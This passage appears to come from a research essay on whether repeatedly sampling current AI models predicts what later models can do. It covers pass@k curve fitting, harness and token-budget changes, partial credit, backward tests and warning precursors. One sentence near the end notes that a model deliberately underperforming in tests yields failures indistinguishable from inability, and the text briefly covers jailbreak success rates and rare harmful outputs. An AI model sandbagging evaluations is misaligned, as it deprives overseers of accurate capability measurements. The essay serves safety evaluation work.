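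An index can miss such a jump because it averages over many benchmarks. If most ARC-AGI-3 environments require the same few skills, such as testing a guess about the rules and remembering the result, a model that acquires those skills will improve on nearly all of them at once. This happened with the Manufactoria test puzzles, which were all solved by one method. Developers could also have trained their models on similar games once the benchmark was public. In either case, a forecaster might predict the index correctly but fail to anticipate the jump on the benchmark.

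Astra also has a much higher score, which the same model achieved in a different harness that the ARC Prize Foundation calls a provider adapter. OpenAI says that Astra saturates ARC-AGI-3 with this score of 99.9%. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the provider adapter let the model keep its internal reasoning from one move to the next. The standard harness discards that reasoning after every move so that the foundation can compare different companies' models on equal terms.

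The remaining 37 points therefore came from giving Astra access to its earlier reasoning. Without that memory, an agent may have to work out the rules again before each move, and a fresh attempt in the same harness would have the same problem. The adapter score is the better guide to what Astra can do with suitable software, while 62.7% is the fair score to compare with the March results. Without knowing how the March models would have done with a similar memory, nobody can attribute the whole rise from 0.50% to 99.9% to better models. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* adds that rival developers have no access to the adapter.

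The ARC-AGI-3 scores can't directly test whether repeated sampling would have given a warning. The benchmark measures how efficiently an agent learns as well as whether it completes levels, so a score of 0.50% doesn't mean that one attempt in 200 succeeded. In a thousand tries, Opus 4.6 might have completed many of the levels, or hardly any. Finding out would require running it several hundred times on each environment, with and without memory between moves, and counting the levels it completed at least once.

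## How to tell when a sampling preview is uninformative

When a model has failed every attempt at a task, four checks can help an evaluator judge how strongly those failures suggest that later models will fail too, though each check can mislead in a different way. The evaluator can extrapolate the pass@k curve, change the conditions of each attempt, look for progress within failed attempts, and try the preview on an older model whose successor already exists.

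### Extrapolating the pass@k curve

Extrapolation is the check that takes the least compute because it uses attempts the evaluator has already made. The evaluator fits a curve to the share of tasks solved and extends it to far more attempts than anyone could run to estimate how many more tasks would be solved.

A common method fits a straight line to pass@k against k on logarithmic scales. Kazdan and colleagues show that the data violate the fit's assumptions, because the points all come from the same attempts and some are much less precise than others. The line often rises above 100%. Another method sorts problems into bins by observed success rate and fits a distribution to the bins, but it consistently predicts too few successes at large k.

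Kazdan and colleagues instead assume that each problem's success rate p comes from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. They choose the α and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable, which is called a beta-binomial fit, and then average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the distribution:

pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

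B is the beta function, which standard software can evaluate. At large k, the share of unsolved problems shrinks in proportion to k^(−α). If α is 0.3, every tenfold increase in attempts solves about half of the remaining problems.

They also choose adaptively which problem to try next. Each attempt goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the one with the fewest attempts. In one of their simulations, the model has a 30% chance per attempt of solving each of 50 easy problems and no chance of solving another 50. Solving every easy problem once takes about 167 attempts, and the rest go to the unsolvable ones. With 10,000 attempts in total, each unsolvable problem gets nearly 200, compared with 100 if the evaluator spreads the attempts evenly. The advantage mostly disappears when most of the problems are hard, which is often the case in tests of dangerous capabilities.

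On recorded attempts at mathematics, programming and jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own rules), the new method's predictions were the most accurate, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'. In a simulation with 64 problems and 256 attempts in total, the typical error in predicting pass@1,000 was 17 percentage points for the binned method and 0.4 for the beta-binomial fit. Adaptive sampling cut these errors to 5 and 0.2 points. However, the simulation favors the new method because the simulated success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is a beta distribution, as the fit assumes.

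No such curve can distinguish a success rate of zero from a very small one. Suppose a model has failed 1,000 times at each of 50 problems. If its true success rate on all of them is one in 100,000, there is a 61% chance that all 50,000 attempts fail, as they would at a rate of zero. Yet with 100,000 attempts per problem, the model would solve about 32 of the 50 if its rate were one in 100,000, and none if it were zero. A beta distribution assumes that every problem is eventually solvable. Kazdan and colleagues also tried a version with a separate group of problems whose success rate is exactly zero, but failures alone can't determine how large that group should be.

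The assumption makes a large difference on real data. A beta distribution fitted to GPT-5's FrontierMath scores after one run and after 32 runs predicts that the model would solve about 65% of the problems in 10,000 runs. Epoch AI extrapolated from the same runs and put the ceiling below 50%. The beta curve probably rises too steeply, since it predicts a gain of nearly three points from the last doubling of runs, and the actual gain was 1.5. Some of the problems also had wrong answer keys, so it would have been realistic to include a group of problems with a zero success rate.

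### Forecasts for the same model over more queries

A pass@k curve, like most forecasts of rare behaviour, describes one fixed model. For example, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) considers a developer who tests a model on perhaps 1,000 queries and then releases it to users who send 100,000. Even if no test query produces a harmful answer, one of the users' queries might.

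One forecasting method estimates the probability p that an answer to each test query shows the behaviour, then converts p to a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest-scoring queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to rarer queries. In tests that asked Claude models for instructions for making dangerous substances, the forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

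The method works without any observed harmful answers because, in most of the tests, the researchers directly calculated the probability that the model would write a particular harmful text. An evaluator could do the same for a capability only if they already had a correct solution, and the probability of that one solution can be far below the probability that the model solves the task in any way.

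Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of samples in another way. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered model, and correct for the alteration:

estimated rate = average of [P_original(answer) / P_altered(answer)], counting harmless answers as zero

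This method matches ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and can measure a rate of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. Such rare answers matter in practice. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but sampling 10,000 answers per request produced at least one harmful answer for 74% of them.

In principle, an evaluator could use the same correction to study missed capabilities, by sampling solutions from a new model and weighting them by their probability under the old model. This would probably fail for agents, because the old model may assign an extremely low probability to any particular transcript from the new one, as in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. The estimate would then be near zero even if the old model often succeeded with different solutions.

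Rare harmful answers also differ from rare successes at a hard task. A model may be able to write the harmful answer but rarely do so because it was trained to refuse. Neither method predicts what a successor model will be able to do. Schaeffer (2026) does forecast a different model's performance, predicting the pass@k of the most expensive model in a series from cheaper ones. Using the probabilities that the models assign to reference solutions gave stable results across five orders of magnitude, but this also requires having the solutions.

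### Changing the depth, tools or harness

To find out whether the setup caused the failures, an evaluator can keep the number of attempts the same and change one condition at a time. For example, each attempt could get twice as many turns, a search tool, a different harness or the results of its own tests. If the model then solves a task it had failed on every attempt, the earlier failures were not due to a limit of the model.

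A new harness can have a very large effect. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* describes a benchmark of buffer overflows, a kind of programming error that attackers can exploit. GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of the examples. In a new harness called Project Naptime, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when given several attempts.

A longer token budget can have a similar effect. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 models trained by reinforcement learning with the reasoning models they started from, giving each model eight attempts per problem. Yang picked out the problems on which the trained models finished more often and scored higher within 4,000 tokens, then measured both sets of models on separate attempts. The trained models scored 68% on these problems and the starting models 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting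 models scored 80%. Someone who tested only at 4,000 tokens would have credited the training with ability the starting models already had.

Changes meant to help can also lower performance. Zhai and colleagues' starting agent answered fewer comparison questions on a single attempt when it could search more often. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) compared fresh attempts at formal proofs with retries that could use feedback from the proof checker. For one of the models, retrying with the failed proof and its error message helped on isolated problems, including one from the 1963 International Mathematical Olympiad, but did worse than fresh attempts on several problems that ordinary sampling solves reliably. The study used only 11 problems per model, so it can't show how common either effect is, but it is a good reason to run the new condition alongside the old one rather than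 in place of it.

When an evaluator tests whether a change in setup helps a model with tasks it failed, the original setup also needs a second batch of attempts. A model with a 5% success rate on a task has a 60% chance of failing ten attempts in a row, and a 40% chance of at least one success in the next ten. An evaluator who selects the tasks with ten failures and adds a search tool will therefore see some new successes even if the tool is useless. If no change helps, a harness that nobody tried might still have worked.

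### Partial credit that rises while full success stays at zero

Partial credit can show that models are improving at a task none of them completes. The evaluator scores every failed attempt, for example by steps completed or tests passed, and compares scores across successive models or versions of one model saved during training.

Comparing the average number of steps completed needs far fewer attempts than counting complete successes. On The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 and the April version of Mythos Preview differed by six steps on average. If the number of steps typically varies by about six from run to run, a six-step gap over ten runs of each model is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in complete runs could easily have been due to chance.

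A useless attempt can still earn partial credit, as Manufactoria programs that reject every tape do. It helps to score some deliberately worthless attempts first and treat their score as the zero point. Progress can also stop short of the goal, as it did on the PREPEND puzzles.

The spread of the scores is often more useful than the average. An agent that always stops at step 16 of 32 has probably met a single obstacle, while one that stops anywhere between steps 5 and 27 may have the same average but fails in many places. Some tasks give no partial scores, as when a proof checker only accepts or rejects.

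### Testing the preview on an older model

An evaluator can test how well sampling previews have worked by using an older model to predict the results of a successor that has already been released. The evaluator fixes a list of tasks, samples the older model heavily on all of them, and then runs the successor on the same tasks in the same harness. A task should count as solved only if the successor succeeds reliably, say in at least half of its attempts, because a sampling preview predicts reliable success.

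Suppose there are 100 tasks and the older model gets 256 attempts at each. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Older model's result | Tasks | Solved by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at the first try | 30 | 30 |
| Solved only in later attempts | 25 | 20 |
| Never solved in 256 attempts | 45 | 25 |

The preview predicted that the new model would solve the 25 tasks in the middle row, and 20 of those predictions (80%) were correct. But the new model solved 45 tasks that the older one had not solved on its first try, and the preview predicted only 20 of those (44%). The other 25 were missed capabilities. Reporting only the 80% would make the method look much better than it was.

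The example also shows that zero successes in repeated sampling can be weak evidence that a newer model will fail. The new model solved 64% of the 70 tasks that the older model failed at first. It solved 80% of those that the older model later solved at least once, and 56% of the 45 that the older model never solved. Someone who assumed the new model would fail those 45 tasks would have been wrong about more than half of them.

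Even with 100 tasks, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 59% to 93% for the 80% figure and 30% to 60% for the 44% figure. Some of the apparent misses may also be due to chance. If the older model had a 0.3% chance per attempt on each of the 25 missed tasks, a second batch of 256 attempts would produce at least one success on about half of them. Repeated sampling is also expensive for long agent tasks. At the $80 limit per attempt on The Last Ones, 256 attempts would cost about $20,000 for a single task and $2 million for a hundred.

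A good result on one pair of models may not carry over to the next, because developers change how they train. A test on two models from before reasoning training would have given little idea of what sampling could anticipate once developers began using it. The successor may also have trained on the tasks after they became public, which would make sampling look like a worse predictor than it is.

### Published tests of this kind

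Nobody seems to have published a full test of this kind on two generations of frontier models. Epoch AI sampled models heavily on FrontierMath but did not publish which of those problems later models solved. The closest published work compares small models with further-trained versions of the same models.

Yang's comparison of 20 pairs of models is favourable to sampling. Problems that only one model in a pair could solve added at most 2.1 percentage points to the trained model's score on any of the four test sets. The trained model solved 144 physics problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts, but only about five of these (3.5%) held up as new abilities when Yang resampled the problems or read the solutions. Eight failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 31%, and most of the apparent misses came from too few attempts or flawed solutions. Any backward test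 with small samples will exaggerate the number of missed capabilities in the same way.

In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) studies which individual problems models get better at after further training. The study covers two starting models with 1.5 billion parameters and 18 further-trained versions, most of them from other groups. Duan sampled the starting models 256 times on most problems and kept those they solved at least once but in fewer than about 10% of attempts. Among these, a problem's original success rate correlated only weakly with how much that rate improved (0.19 for one starting model and 0.29 for the other, where 1 would mean that both measures put the problems in the same order).

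The gains of another trained version of the same starting model were a better guide to a new version's gains, with a correlation of 0.52 or 0.34, compared with 0.36 or 0.17 for the best signal from the starting model alone. This advantage shrank but remained when Duan used separate samples to remove an error that both sides of the comparison shared. But the two starting models mostly improved on different problems, with a correlation of 0.25, which is discouraging for previewing a new generation, since it has a different starting model. Duan excluded problems with no successes, so the study doesn't measure how many capabilities were missed.

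Other work uses repeated sampling to choose which version of a model to train further:

- *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) proposes picking the version with the highest pass@k at large k.
- *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) finds that versions with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally have a higher pass@k after it.
- *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) reports a similar result for robot control, but only among versions with about the same success rate at one attempt. On some tasks, a much earlier and less reliable version eventually did best after enough training.

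These results support the idea behind sampling previews. But they rank models by their average scores and don't reveal which unsolved tasks will fall.

Average scores can hide a mismatch between the tasks that two models solve. In *Blind Spots* (2026), a model with nine billion parameters solved 84.0% of a set of command-line tasks in 32 attempts, while the much stronger GLM-5.2 solved 72.8% in one attempt and 92.0% in 32. So GLM-5.2 could solve at least 8% of the tasks that the small model's attempts did not preview, even though the small model's score was higher than GLM-5.2's single-attempt score.

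The evidence therefore favours sampling previews when a developer gives a small reasoning model more training of a familiar kind in mathematics or physics. It is less favourable for agents, because Zhu and colleagues' trained agents still outperformed the starting models at up to 128 attempts. There is hardly any evidence either way for a new generation of frontier models.

### Whether precursors appear first

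Many safety plans assume that evaluators will see a weaker precursor ability before a dangerous one arrives. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, early versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks explicitly discussed the margin between the two, and OpenAI's depended on it. The paper argues that such plans require that a measurable precursor exists and that evaluators detect it in time. They can fail if the gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability is shorter than the interval between tests, or if both abilities appear together, for example because a better harness improves both at once.

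In a sampling preview, the precursor is an occasional success at the dangerous task itself. How much warning this gives depends on the number of attempts. Suppose a model's error rate per step halves every four months on the earlier example of a task with 100 independent steps. An evaluator who makes 300 attempts will probably see a success once the model completes 1% of its runs, almost 11 months before it completes half of them. An evaluator who makes ten attempts can't count on seeing one until the model completes about 26% of its runs, less than four months before it completes half. If a new training method teaches the model to repair most of its errors, its success rate can jump between two tests without any warning to either evaluator.

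Evaluators can look for other precursors, such as a change inside the model, but they have to know which ones matter. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports forecasts of when an ability will appear during training. Its example of an ability with a known precursor is the induction head, a part of a network that continues patterns from earlier in the text. The paper notes that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor and that its methods may not work on frontier models. Measuring how often a warning sign gives a false alarm requires training runs in which the ability never appears, and frontier developers don't have any. The paper suggests creating them by removing the training signal the ability depends on.

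A model that deliberately underperforms in tests will also produce zeros, and none of these checks reliably distinguishes that from inability.

### Matching the signs to a method

Failed attempts often contain signs of why sampling is uninformative, and these signs suggest which other method to use. The last column of the table lists a source that proposes or tests the method for that purpose. Where the entry is "inference", no source directly links the sign to the method, and the link is based on the cases and calculations above.

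| Sign | Method to add | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks still fall as attempts increase | More attempts on the unsolved tasks and an extrapolated pass@k curve | Kazdan and colleagues |
| Attempts end at the limit on turns or tokens | A larger budget per attempt, with the same number of attempts | McFadyen and colleagues |
| Attempts fail for lack of information or because of badly formed tool calls | A search tool or a different harness | Inference |
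| A long task has stages that every solution must pass through | Milestone tests of each stage | Højmark and colleagues |
| Partial credit rises from model to model, but no attempt succeeds | Repeated tests of the stage where attempts stop | Inference |
| The agent makes sensible moves but doesn't recover from mistakes | Runs that start just after a mistake | Inference from Zhu and colleagues |
| Scores are at chance, but solved examples exist | Fine-tuning on several amounts of data, or hints | Snell and colleagues; van Adrichem and colleagues |
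| All current models fail, but they differ on easier tasks | A trend forecast across models | Ho and colleagues |
| Strong models keep giving the same "wrong" answer | An expert check of the answer key and the verifier | Inference |
| The next model will use a new kind of training | A wider margin for error, then a new backward test once the model exists | Inference |
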